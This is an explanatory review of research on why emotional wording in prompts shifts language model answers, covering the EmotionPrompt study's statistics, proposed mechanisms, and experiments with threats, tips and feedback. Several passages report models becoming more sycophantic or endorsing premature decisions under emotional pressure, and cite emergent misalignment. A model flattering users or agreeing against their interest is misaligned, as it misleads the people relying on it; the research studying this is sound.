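# Why emotional wording in prompts changes language model outputs: the proposed mechanisms and the evidence for them

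## What emotional wording does to a model's answers, and five proposed reasons

A large language model is a program that continues text. People direct it with a prompt, which states a task and any context the task needs. Emotional wording is the part of a prompt that expresses feeling, stakes, encouragement or pressure without changing the task. For example, a prompt might say "Determine whether a movie review is positive or negative" and then add "This is very important to my career". The added sentence contains no information about the movie, and the answer is usually the same with or without it. In some experiments, though, answers got slightly better with emotional wording, and in others slightly worse, and researchers do not agree on why.

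### The EmotionPrompt study

Most later work starts from an experiment in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wrote eleven sentences, which they called emotional stimuli, and added them to the end of ordinary prompts, a method they named EmotionPrompt. They drew the sentences from three areas of psychology: self-monitoring, or adjusting one's behaviour to how others will see it; social cognitive theory, in which belief in one's own abilities raises effort and persistence; and cognitive emotion regulation, which includes seeing a difficulty in a better light.

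One of the eleven stimuli is the sentence about the user's career, another applies pressure ("You'd better be sure."), and a third is encouraging ("Take pride in your work and give it your best."). Some are hardly emotional. One asks for an answer plus a confidence score between 0 and 1. A compound stimulus asks for a confidence score and a short explanation of the reasons, then mentions the user's career. These two change what the model has to produce, so they fall outside the definition of emotional wording above.

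Li and colleagues chose these sentences as a way to regulate a model's emotions and tap its motivation, but the benchmark scores do not show whether the sentences work that way. They also note that their results are puzzling, because psychologists have not found that emotional stimuli simply improve people's reasoning.

They tested six models (Flan-T5-Large, Vicuna, Llama 2, BLOOM, ChatGPT and GPT-4) on 45 tasks. Instruction Induction supplied 24 fairly simple tasks, such as giving the plural of a word, finding an antonym or adding two numbers, which are scored by the percentage of correct answers. The other 21 came from BIG-Bench, whose makers considered its tasks beyond most language models. These tasks include judging what caused an event and working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. On the BIG-Bench scale, 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert, and a model can score below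 0. Most tasks had 100 test items, but a few had far fewer, and the smallest, which asks for a sentence in formal language, had 15.

Emotional stimuli improved performance by a relative 8.00% on Instruction Induction and 115% on BIG-Bench. They also improved human ratings and scores on a truthfulness test.

### What the 8% and the 115% consist of

Li and colleagues tested prompts written by people and prompts generated by APE, a method in which a language model proposes the instruction. On Instruction Induction they gave the model either no worked examples or five, and on BIG-Bench they gave it none. For each setting they published the score of the original prompt, the average score over all eleven stimuli, and a "max" score, which keeps the best of the eleven results on each task.

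The table shows those scores as means over the six models. The percentages are arithmetic on the published scores.

| Setting | Original | Average stimulus | Best stimulus | Gain, average | Gain, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, human prompts, no examples | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 | 0.6% | 6.95% |
| Instruction Induction, APE prompts, no examples | 48.75 | 48.84 | 52.35 | 0.2% | 7.38% |
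| Instruction Induction, human prompts, five examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 | 4.3% | 9.23% |
| Instruction Induction, APE prompts, five examples | 46.68 | 48.41 | 50.62 | 3.7% | 8.44% |
| BIG-Bench, human prompts | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 | 4.4% | 17.3% |
| BIG-Bench, APE prompts | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 | 117.6% | 212.6% |

Averaging the values in the last column reproduces both headline figures. The mean of 6.95, 7.38, 9.23 and 8.44 is 8.00% for Instruction Induction, and the mean of 17.3 and 212.6 is 115% for BIG-Bench. The headline figures therefore describe the best stimulus. The same calculation for the average stimulus gives about 2.2% on Instruction Induction and 61% on BIG-Bench.

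The BIG-Bench figure is large mostly because one baseline was very low. Without a stimulus, the APE prompts scored 2.39 on a scale where guessing earns 0, so even a small gain in points is a large percentage increase. The best stimulus raised their score to 7.47, still below the 10.16 that human-written prompts scored without one. Three quarters of the rise came from two models, ChatGPT (5.12 to 18.00) and GPT-4 (6.70 to 16.79). On the human-written prompts, the best stimulus added 1.76 points out of 100.

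The 8% figure has a different problem, which is selection bias. In the plainest setting, human prompts without examples, the average stimulus moved the mean by a third of a point and the best stimulus per task moved it by 3.59 points, so nearly all of the gain came from choosing the best stimulus for each task. Suppose the stimuli do nothing, and a model's true accuracy on some task is 50%. A test of 100 items measures that accuracy with a standard error of 5 points. The highest of eleven independent measurements would, on average, be about 1.59 standard errors too high, or nearly 8 points. The eleven prompts were tested on the same items, so their errors are correlated and the real inflation must be smaller. But averaging over 24 tasks does not remove it, because the best stimulus is chosen separately for each task. A fair test would choose the stimulus on one set of items and score it on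 another.

The average stimulus is therefore the better guide, and in the same plain setting it raised some models' scores and lowered others. Vicuna rose from 44.91 to 50.56, Llama 2 from 33.46 to 35.95 and ChatGPT from 75.20 to 76.85. Flan-T5 fell from 25.25 to 22.93, BLOOM from 50.33 to 46.61 and GPT-4 from 80.75 to 78.96. Li and colleagues' claim that the method improves every model holds here only for the best stimulus. On BIG-Bench with human prompts, even the best stimulus lowered Flan-T5's score, from 4.66 to 4.00.

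The strongest evidence for a real effect comes from the tests with human-written prompts and five worked examples. Averaged over all the emotional stimuli, not just the best one, scores rose for all six models, by amounts from 0.12 points for Vicuna to 4.05 for BLOOM. Whether emotion caused the gains is harder to say, because the comparison was with the bare prompt and not with a prompt that included an equally long unemotional sentence. Adding an unemotional sentence can also change scores a lot. The only one tested, "Let's think step by step", cut GPT-4's score on Instruction Induction from 80.75 to 59.72 when the prompt had no examples.

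No stimulus worked best on every benchmark. The sentence about the user's career did best on Instruction Induction but poorly on BIG-Bench. The compound stimulus did best on BIG-Bench, but it also asks for reasons and a confidence score, and those requests may explain part of its success. Combining stimuli did not help much. Li and colleagues tried fifteen combinations with ChatGPT on seven tasks, and a combination beat the best single stimulus on only one of them.

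In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues tested newer models and found mostly small changes in accuracy that varied by task and model. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026), a user's distress made five of six commercial models more willing to endorse premature decisions. An explanation therefore has to account for the improvements reported in 2023 and also for why the effects are usually small, depend on the task, and sometimes make the answer worse.

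### How a prompt becomes an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce the transformer as the standard architecture for such models. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, the token's activations, and updates that list in a stack of layers. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), slightly simplified, the update at layer *l* is

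h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h(l) is the token's list after layer *l*, a(l) is the contribution of attention and f(l) the contribution of a feed-forward network. Attention moves information between tokens: at a given token, it draws on earlier tokens, with weights that depend on what the model learned in training. The feed-forward network works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the text and runs again.

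Each layer only adds to the running list of activations, so researchers can look for a concept as a single direction in them, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) does. They can also add a vector along that direction and see how the output changes.

When the movie-review prompt ends with the career sentence, attention just before the answer can draw on the tokens "important" and "career", which are absent from the neutral control. This changes the activations at that point, and with them the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". If the model had put 98% on "positive", a small shift leaves the answer the same. If it had put 52% on "positive" and 48% on "negative", the same shift can change the answer. The shift can favor either answer because the career sentence carries no information about the movie. You would expect almost any added sentence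 to cause small changes in both directions, so only a change with a consistent direction needs explaining.

Longer answers leave more room for emotional wording to have an effect. Each token the model writes becomes part of the text it continues, so a shift in the first few words can change everything after them. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed only the first two tokens of the answers of Olmo-3-7B, an openly documented model, so that each answer began with a period, two line breaks and "Okay". The model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, without any new instruction or worked example.

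Training happens in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. This produces a base model, which continues any document it is given. Olmo-3-7B, in the experiment just described, was a base model. Post-training then teaches the model to answer users as an assistant. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) compare the assistant to a character, or persona, that the model writes much as an author writes a character in a novel. Developers cannot specify what this character should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps from what it learned about human behaviour in pretraining.

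### The five explanations

The most general proposed explanation is that the effect comes from training text. On this account, people who write that something matters a great deal tend to get more careful replies, and a model trained to predict human text learns this pattern. Emotional wording then makes a careful answer more likely. It can also make a panicked or flattering answer more likely, if such text followed emotional wording in the training data.

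A more modest explanation is that emotional wording works as emphasis and the emotion is incidental. The wording would raise the instruction's salience, meaning how strongly the instruction governs the answer compared with the rest of the prompt.

Emotional wording may instead improve answers by making the model write out more of its working, or check more, before it settles on an answer.

Li and colleagues favoured the explanation that the emotional stimulus shifts the model's attention weights, so that it draws more on the words of the task. They based this on a gradient analysis of one small model.

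The last proposed reason is that emotional wording changes the persona the model adopts. The model would write as the sort of person likely to answer that user, and someone whose career is at stake or who is close to tears would draw a different sort of person than someone who just wants a label for a movie review.

More than one of these explanations could be correct. The training-text explanation concerns where the effect comes from, the attention explanation concerns processing inside the network, and the length explanation concerns the visible answer. An association learned in pretraining could act through attention, bring out a more conscientious persona and produce a longer answer, in which case all of them would be partly right. Experiments can still distinguish them, because each describes a different step between the emotional wording and the answer.

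| Explanation | Step between stimulus and answer | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Associations from training text | A learned pairing of stakes with careful writing | Removing the pairing from the training text weakens the effect, and an arbitrary phrase put in its place acquires it |
| Salience of instructions | The instruction governs the answer more strongly | Emphasis without emotion does as much, and gains appear where the model had neglected part of the instruction |
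| Longer or more effortful answers | More text or more checking before the final answer | The gain disappears when length and form stay fixed |
| Redistributed attention | Different attention weights on the words of the task | Restoring the neutral control's weights removes the gain, with the stimulus still in the prompt |
| Shift in persona | A different character behind the answer | Traits that have nothing to do with the task, such as tone or readiness to agree, shift along with accuracy |

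Scrambling an emotional message is one way to distinguish some of these explanations. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a model stuck in a loop over a broken tool, but its design would also suit ordinary prompts. One condition presents a scrambled version of the emotional message, and others vary the message's structure and register separately. The conditions are meant to separate three possible causes, which are how much attention the text attracts, which words it contains, and what it does in the conversation. If a scrambled message works as well as an intact one, that is evidence against the persona account, since a jumble of words is a poor cue for any particular character. If only the intact message works, the words alone cannot be the cause.

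### Why a correct prediction is not enough

All five accounts predict that the career sentence can improve an answer, so observing an improvement barely helps to distinguish between them. An observation multiplies the odds between two accounts by the ratio of its probabilities under each. Suppose, for illustration, that a small gain on some task had a probability of 70% under the training-text account and 60% under the persona account. Seeing the gain would multiply the odds in favor of the training-text account by 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17. A researcher who favored either account could see a dozen results with similar ratios as growing support for it, but a colleague who favored the other could claim nearly all of the same support.

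Each proposed reason should be tested by whether its intermediate step occurs and produces the effect. When a cause produces its effect through a specified intermediate step, this is called mediation, and fully demonstrating it requires three results. Emotional wording must change the intermediate step. Changing that step alone, with no emotional wording in the prompt, must change the answer. Holding the step at the value it has under a neutral prompt, while the emotional wording stays in place, must remove the effect. A finding that emotional prompts come with longer answers, or with different attention weights, shows only the first of these.

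In the mathematics experiment by Wang and colleagues, the "Okay" opening raised accuracy and lengthened the average response from about 4,800 tokens to about 6,700, as the length account predicts. But some other openings produced responses roughly twice as long as the "Okay" ones and scored below the model with no fixed opening. When the researchers cut all the responses off at equal lengths, "Okay" still scored highest at every length limit from 1,000 tokens upward, so length alone does not explain the pattern.

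"Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in one late stage of Olmo's training data, which suggests where the cue got its power. The researchers note that this correlation does not establish a cause, so they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout that stage and trained the model on the result. The unrelated phrase then worked as an instruction to reason. "Think duck duck goose" gave 17% accuracy on the mathematics problems, against 6% for a model trained on the unedited text, and "Think step by step" gave 15%.

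This result carries over only to a limited extent. The accuracies are low because the training runs were short. "Think step by step" also still worked in the edited model, where accuracy with it rose from 12% to 15%, so removing a phrase from one stage of training does not erase what the model learned earlier. Wang and colleagues also tested a reasoning instruction, not emotional wording. The matching experiment for emotional wording would replace phrases about stakes and careers with an arbitrary phrase, retrain the model, and check whether the arbitrary phrase starts to work.

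Researchers can also run a version of the test without retraining the model, by adding a vector to its activations and observing how its output changes. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, after checking which concepts correlated with the model's stated preferences. Because this method changes the activations directly, researchers still have to show that an ordinary sentence in a prompt changes them in the same way.

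## Theory: what models learn from training text about stakes and care

The training-text explanation assumes that people reply more carefully to someone who says a lot depends on the answer, and that models learn this pattern from their writing. There is good evidence that models learn patterns of this kind, but very little evidence for or against the claim about people.

Training would teach a model something about emotion because people's emotions affect what they write. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that a frustrated customer words a reply differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents the frustration will predict the next words better. With a statement of stakes, the model also has to learn what sort of reply follows, because the person who writes the statement is usually not the person who answers it.

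### A prompt as evidence about its source

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this idea to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. For example, after lines giving Einstein's and Gandhi's nationalities, GPT-3 rates "Polish" the most probable way to finish a line about Marie Curie, although nobody trained it on lists like that.

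In their theory, every training document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual layout of a short biography, which governs what tends to follow what. To predict the document well, a model must infer the concept from the words so far, and it treats a prompt the same way:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Each possible concept implies a prediction, and the model's output is the average of these predictions, weighted by how probable each concept is given the prompt. This is Bayesian inference, and it is implicit because nobody gives the network a list of concepts.

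Xie and colleagues tested the idea on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Small transformers trained on this text learned from examples in a prompt, and did better with more and longer examples. Transformers trained on a single concept lacked this ability, and learning from examples also failed when prompts were built from concepts absent from the training text. By analogy, if training text never pairs stakes with care, a model has no basis for inferring care from a sentence about stakes. But the theory assumes that the model fits its training text perfectly, and it covers worked examples, not remarks about someone's career.

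An experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) comes a little closer, because the hidden variable is the author. Andreas generated 10,000 short documents for an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author, each with different beliefs, and trained a small network on them without author labels. A simple classifier could still identify the author's type from the network's activations at the fifth statement with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for one type of author, 89% of its output matched that type. A model might infer a persona from a prompt in the same way.

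### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training text on some kind of question comes from two sources. A casual source supplies 70% of the text and is right 60% of the time, and a careful source supplies 30% and is right 80% of the time. With no clue about which source to imitate, a model that imitates this mixture will be right 66% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66).

If the prompt also includes a stakes phrase that is four times as frequent in the careful source as in the other, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the careful source by four, from 0.43 to 1.71, which is a probability of 0.63. Expected accuracy rises by nearly seven points, to 0.37 × 0.6 + 0.63 × 0.8, or about 0.73, even though the phrase contains no information about the question.

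Post-training teaches most assistants to answer carefully by default. If we represent this by raising the prior for the careful source to 0.95, the same phrase adds less than one point. The table also includes the case where the phrase is four times as frequent in the casual source.

| Prior for the careful source | Phrase more frequent in | Posterior for the careful source | Expected accuracy | Change in points |
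|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | careful source | 0.63 | 0.660 to 0.726 | +6.6 |
| 0.95 | careful source | 0.99 | 0.790 to 0.797 | +0.7 |
| 0.30 | casual source | 0.10 | 0.660 to 0.619 | −4.1 |
| 0.95 | casual source | 0.83 | 0.790 to 0.765 | −2.5 |

This would account for the small effects in recent models. With a prior of 0.95, no phrase could add more than one point, because the careful source is right only 80% of the time, but a phrase could subtract much more. A model that is careful by default should therefore lose more from a badly chosen phrase than it gains from a good one. The scores from Li and colleagues don't show this pattern for GPT-4. The average stimulus lowered GPT-4's score by 1.79 points without worked examples and raised it by 1.99 with five.

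### Whether models really are Bayesian

The strict form of the theory is probably wrong. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data does not matter. Suppose a model has seen the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and has to forecast the next one. If it first makes up results for other patients, its forecast should on average stay the same, since made-up results add no information. Models including Llama 2 and GPT-4 violated this property in some settings, and their forecasts drifted as the run of invented data got longer. Their uncertainty also failed to shrink with more data as a Bayesian learner's would. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) still defends a version of the Bayesian view.

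This dispute matters less for emotional wording. A sentence about the user's career is a single clue, not a series of interchangeable data points, and the training-text account needs only that the clue shifts the answer toward the text that usually followed it. A model that shifted by half the Bayesian amount would still fit the account, but you could no longer use a corpus frequency to calculate the gain.

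### Pretraining or post-training

The explanation so far is that models learn this behaviour in pretraining, but they could also learn it in post-training. Developers commonly ask people to compare answers, then train a reward model to predict those people's preferences and train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters preferred thorough or reassuring answers when a user sounded worried, the assistant would learn to give worried users such answers, even if people on forums don't. Raters can prefer incorrect answers, so the assistant could learn to give those too.

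| | If the pairing comes from pretraining | If the pairing comes from post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | The effect is already there, and probably larger, since the model does not yet answer carefully by default | No consistent effect until post-training |
| Rare phrasings | Weaker than common ones, unless the model generalises by meaning | About as strong, if a rater would recognise the worry |
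| Other languages | Follows the writing habits of each language, and is weak where text is scarce | Resembles the effect in the raters' language, or fades outside it |

The evidence on each row is limited. In Li and colleagues' tests with human-written prompts, BLOOM, a base model, had the largest average drop without worked examples and the largest average gain with five. Its strong reaction before any post-training fits the pretraining version of the theory, but a learned link between stakes and care does not easily explain why the reaction changed sign.

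Zhao and colleagues compared emotional sentences written by four graduate students with sentences written by GPT-4o, using one model and 219 medical questions. The two sets gave the same overall pattern. Neither changed accuracy much, so the comparison can't show whether natural human wording carries a stronger association. It also wasn't designed to compare rare phrases with common ones.

The best evidence on other languages concerns politeness. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) collected 22,500 prompts and responses from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish, and scored the responses on eight qualities such as clarity and depth. Courteous or direct prompts worked best in English, deferential and indirect ones in Hindi, and assertive ones in Spanish. You would expect this if models absorb the habits of each language. But each language had its own set of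 prompts, so some of the difference could come from the prompts themselves. The scores also measure writing quality more than correctness.

In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior*, Patel and Liang (2026) found that positive emotional wording made answers more accurate and less toxic but also more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter the user. The added sycophancy points towards post-training, because raters who like agreeable answers would produce it. But so would a pretraining corpus in which people are agreeable to those who are nice to them, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

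### Can a cue about the source change accuracy?

The worked example depends on a model answering better when the prompt suggests a better source. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested this almost directly in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, using web domains instead of emotional wording. They put each document's domain before its text for the first 90% of pretraining, then trained on plain text for the last 10%. They then put a domain before test questions, without any solved examples in the prompt.

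The model scored 60.9% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, when the prompt began with the domain of the trivia site Fact Monster. It scored 53.6% with the domain of the message board 4chan and 54.7% with no domain. On the other three reported tests, it also scored higher with Fact Monster than with no domain, and lower with 4chan. A cue about where text comes from can therefore raise or lower accuracy without giving any information about the question.

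The comparison with an ordinary model is less encouraging for emotional prompts. Gao and colleagues also trained a model of the same size without the domains, and gave both models an invented domain suited to each of ten tests. The ordinary model's average barely moved, from 55.7% to 55.8%. This is unsurprising, because its training didn't pair addresses with documents, but it means that a suggestive phrase doesn't automatically raise accuracy. The training text has to contain the pairing. Career sentences would appear there as ordinary words, but how consistently good answers follow them is an open question.

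Results from a model trained on labelled documents may also not apply to one trained without labels. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial grammars, training with such labels made models worse at inferring hidden properties from short texts. An ordinary model might therefore pick up subtle cues better than the one Gao and colleagues built.

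Code provides a more dramatic example but weaker evidence. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), code models that solved 41.1% to 54.9% of problems when given a correct partial program solved only 0.5% to 3.1% when the partial program contained a potential bug. The models may have inferred a careless programmer and written careless code, but they also had a harder task because they had to work around the bug. In some failures, they wrote the same continuation as they had for the correct partial program, whereas a model that had inferred a careless programmer would be expected to change what it wrote.

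### Familiar wording

Several studies have tested whether prompts work better when their wording resembles the training text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, began with four hand-written prompts that ask for the topic of a news story. The accuracy of OPT, a model with 175 billion parameters, ranged from 40.9% to 71.2% depending on the prompt. They first tried to count how often the prompts appeared in OPT's training data, but found only 9 of an expanded set of 108 there verbatim, so they used perplexity instead. On the news task, perplexity had a correlation of −0.77 with accuracy, so prompts with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate. On movie reviews the correlation was 0.14, a weak correlation in the opposite direction.

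Later results are mixed. *The language of prompting* (2023) reports no significant link between low perplexity and accuracy across models or datasets, and for one LLaMA model, higher-perplexity prompts did better on most datasets. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) reports that machine-generated prompts can be more accurate than human-written ones despite having higher perplexity.

Even a perfect correlation would do little to support the stakes explanation, which depends on a phrase's relative frequency in careful and careless text rather than its familiarity. In the worked example, the gain came from the phrase being four times as frequent in the careful source. A phrase could be rare everywhere and still have that ratio. A very common phrase would have no effect if it appeared equally often before good and bad answers.

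### Tracing answers back to documents

Another approach starts from the answer and looks for the training documents that influenced it. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* for two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million pretraining documents. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of a given answer would change if one document had counted for more in training. Measuring each document's effect exactly would require retraining the model without it.

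For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the 500 most influential documents (in 55% of cases for the smaller model). For mathematical questions, the models relied on a broad set of documents that show how to do that kind of calculation, each with a small influence, and the answer almost never appeared in the top 500. If models learn to take care the way they learn to calculate, that habit would also come from a great many documents.

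The study used 80 plain factual and mathematical questions, but the method would suit emotional wording. A researcher could rank training documents by their influence on one answer, with and without the career sentence in the prompt, and check whether documents that mention stakes rank higher when the sentence is included.

That would still be an estimate. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) shows how far such a ranking can be from establishing a cause. The researchers looked for pretraining documents that strongly activate features linked to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. The models' own pretraining data was not public, so they searched an open corpus that was probably similar. They lacked the resources to add or remove the documents and train again, which would be the decisive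 test, and they state that they have not established causation.

The claim about people could be checked more easily by counting how often statements of stakes come before good and bad answers in a training corpus. No such count appears to have been published. Open corpora exist, and many forums record votes or accepted answers that could serve as a proxy for quality. The count would have to compare answers to similar questions, since people who mention their careers may ask different questions from people who don't.

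### Why the account fits almost any result

Without that count, the ratio of four in the worked example is only an assumption, and the result depends on it. People also write about stakes when they are in a hurry, and hurried exchanges may well contain worse answers. Sofroniew and colleagues found that "urgent" and "bankrupt" were among the words whose likelihood their "desperate" vector increased most in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it isn't obvious that such words tend to precede well-checked answers.

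If a stakes phrase improves accuracy, you can say that training text links stakes with care. If it lowers accuracy, you can say that training text links urgency with haste, and if accuracy doesn't change, that the model was already careful. Each explanation is plausible, but choosing one after seeing the score is not a prediction.

Results with worked examples also seem to conflict with the simple Bayesian version. Five correct examples are already evidence of a careful source, so this version suggests that an emotional stimulus should add less when they are present. In the tests by Li and colleagues with human-written prompts, it added more, an average of 2.05 points with examples and 0.33 without. A defender can reply that the examples tell the model which task to do but not how carefully to do it. That may be right, but the explanation is needed only because the result went against the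 prediction.

Doing a corpus count before testing the prompts would remove this freedom. If the count showed that a phrase mostly precedes poor answers, and the phrase then improved a base model's accuracy, the training-text account would be wrong about that case.

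## Experiments that vary the wording: emotion, instructions and placement

You can test how wording affects a model's answers by changing the prompt and comparing the results, without access to the training text. If two prompts differ in only one feature and their answers differ consistently, that feature affects the answers.

Adding an emotional sentence to a prompt changes several features at once. "This is very important to my career" adds seven words in a particular place, a mention of work, a claim that a lot depends on the answer and perhaps a hint that the model should take care. To find out which of these matters, researchers have to compare the sentence with others that share only some of its features.

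Comparing prompts can show that a plain request to check the answer works as well as an emotional one, but even a perfect set of comparisons can't show whether either request changed the model's attention weights or the persona it adopted. Wording experiments are therefore most useful for testing the salience explanation, which makes claims about the text itself.

### Two versions of the salience explanation

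An emotional sentence might work as an indirect instruction. A person who tells a colleague "this report matters for my career" usually wants the colleague to be careful, and a model might respond as if it had been told to be careful. If so, a direct instruction such as "Check your work" should help about as much.

The emotional sentence might instead mark an instruction already in the prompt as important. If so, capital letters or repetition should also work, and the gains should appear where the model would otherwise neglect an instruction. The model could neglect several requirements in a prompt that asks for a formal summary of under 100 words with no names in it, but almost none in a single arithmetic question. Most benchmarks ask one question at a time, so the gains on them should be small.

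On either version, a sentence that expresses a feeling but contains no request and no claim about importance should do very little.

### Requests inside the EmotionPrompt sentences

Most of the eleven stimuli that Li and colleagues wrote contain a request of some kind.

| Stimulus | What it asks for, apart from its tone |
|---|---|
| EP01 | A confidence score between 0 and 1 |
| EP02 (the career sentence) | Nothing |
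| EP03, EP04 | Certainty ("You'd better be sure." and "Are you sure?") |
| EP05 | Another look at the answer |
| EP06 | A confidence score, a short explanation and a thorough analysis |
| EP07 | Certainty about the final answer, then effort |
| EP08, EP11 | Perseverance in general, with no mention of the answer |
| EP09, EP10 | Focus or effort |

Apart from EP01 and EP06, four of the eleven stimuli (EP03, EP04, EP05 and EP07) resemble an ordinary request to check the answer. Only the career sentence mentions stakes without including a request.

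The effect of the hidden requests is clearest on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions designed to draw out false answers. Li and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers were 75% truthful and 53% informative with the original prompt. EP01, which asks for a confidence score, lowered truthfulness to 61% and raised informativeness to 94%, while the other ten stimuli averaged 82% and 65%. EP01 also had the lowest truthfulness of all the prompts on the other two models, at 12% on Vicuna (77% without a stimulus) and 26% on Flan-T5 (54% without one). Asking for a confidence score may make a model commit to an answer it would otherwise have hedged, which would explain the ChatGPT result. This explanation doesn't work for Vicuna, whose answers to EP01 were also rarely informative.

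Vicuna's results also show that a truthfulness score can be misleading, because a reply that makes no claim can count as truthful. With the career sentence, Vicuna's answers were 97% truthful and 0% informative. "Let's think step by step", which contains no emotion, gave almost the same scores, 99% and 0%.

The experiments with combined stimuli support the same conclusion. Li and colleagues tested four combinations on ChatGPT over seven tasks, with and without EP01, the request for a confidence score. Adding it raised 16 of the 28 scores, lowered 6 and left 6 unchanged. On one task it raised a score from 0.60 to 1.00. These results come from one model and small test sets, but an unemotional request produced some of the larger gains in a study of emotional prompts.

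### Emotional feedback against neutral feedback

The closest thing to a direct test of emotion against plain instruction is a feedback experiment in *HEART* (Pinto, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a model write ten answers to a question and checked them against the correct one. If none was right, they replied to one of the wrong answers with emotional messages from a set of 30 and collected ten new answers, for up to four rounds after the first. A question counted as solved if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 56.9% of questions with these messages and 46.1% with unemotional prompts such as "Reflect on your response."

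That comparison is unfair to the unemotional prompts. Most of the emotional prompts tell the model that its answer was wrong, which was always true at that point, while most of the unemotional ones only ask it to check. That information gives the model an advantage unrelated to emotion.

Pinto and colleagues therefore also compared each emotional message with its neutral version. On Humanity's Last Exam, prompts with fearful messages scored about 47%, compared with 39% for the neutral versions, and prompts with messages of disgust scored 45%, compared with 40%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, removing the emotion made little difference. They conclude that the gains come from the emotion rather than the instructions.

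But the neutral versions of the fearful messages lost their demands for accuracy as well as their emotion. One fearful message says that the answer is incorrect, that this could cause further problems and that it is crucial to get it right, and then asks for a revision. Its neutral version is "Revise your response." The neutral versions of the disgusted messages mostly kept their demands, for example "Eliminate all errors and provide a precise answer." The gap was larger for fear than for disgust, as you would expect if the instructions caused part of the effect. Two emotions are too few to establish this, but the experiment can't rule it out.

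A cleaner version would keep every factual statement and request. The neutral counterpart of the fearful message would then read something like "This answer is incorrect and could cause further problems. Accuracy is essential. Please revise it."

### Orders, threats and tips

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton School tested tone on its own. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, 100 times each. Some prompts began "Please answer the following question" and others "I order you to answer the following question". They counted how many questions each model got right every time, at least 90% of the time, or more than half of the time. Only one of the six comparisons between the polite and commanding prompts was significant. The share of questions that GPT-4o-mini got right more than half of the time was 6.6 percentage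 points higher with the polite prompt.

The instruction on how to format the answer mattered more. Removing it lowered the share of questions answered correctly every time by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o-mini, but did not significantly change the share answered correctly in a majority of attempts. The instruction seems to have made the answers more consistent without giving the model any new knowledge.

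Meincke, Mollick and colleagues later tested threats and rewards on five models in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* (2025), partly in response to Sergey Brin's remark that models tend to do better when people threaten them. The prompts threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy, offered it a thousand or a trillion dollars, or added "This is very important to my career!" Each model answered the GPQA questions and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro 25 times under each prompt.

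With eight variations and five models, each benchmark allows 40 comparisons with the bare prompt. Five were significant on GPQA and ten on MMLU-Pro. You would expect about two per benchmark by chance, so chance doesn't explain all of them, but 14 of the 15 came from two Gemini Flash models. The career sentence changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's GPQA score by 4 points, which was an improvement if the sign follows the convention of the first Wharton report.

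The two largest effects have little to do with emotional emphasis. One prompt put the question inside an email saying that the model would be shut down if it failed. Scores on MMLU-Pro dropped sharply for both Gemini models because they responded to the email instead of answering the question. The other prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's MMLU-Pro score by nearly 10 points. It told the model to act as an expert who needs money for a mother's cancer treatment, said that someone had killed the model's predecessor for not validating its own work, and asked the model to complete the task fully. This prompt combines emotion, an expert role, a reward and a fairly clear hint to check the work, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them.

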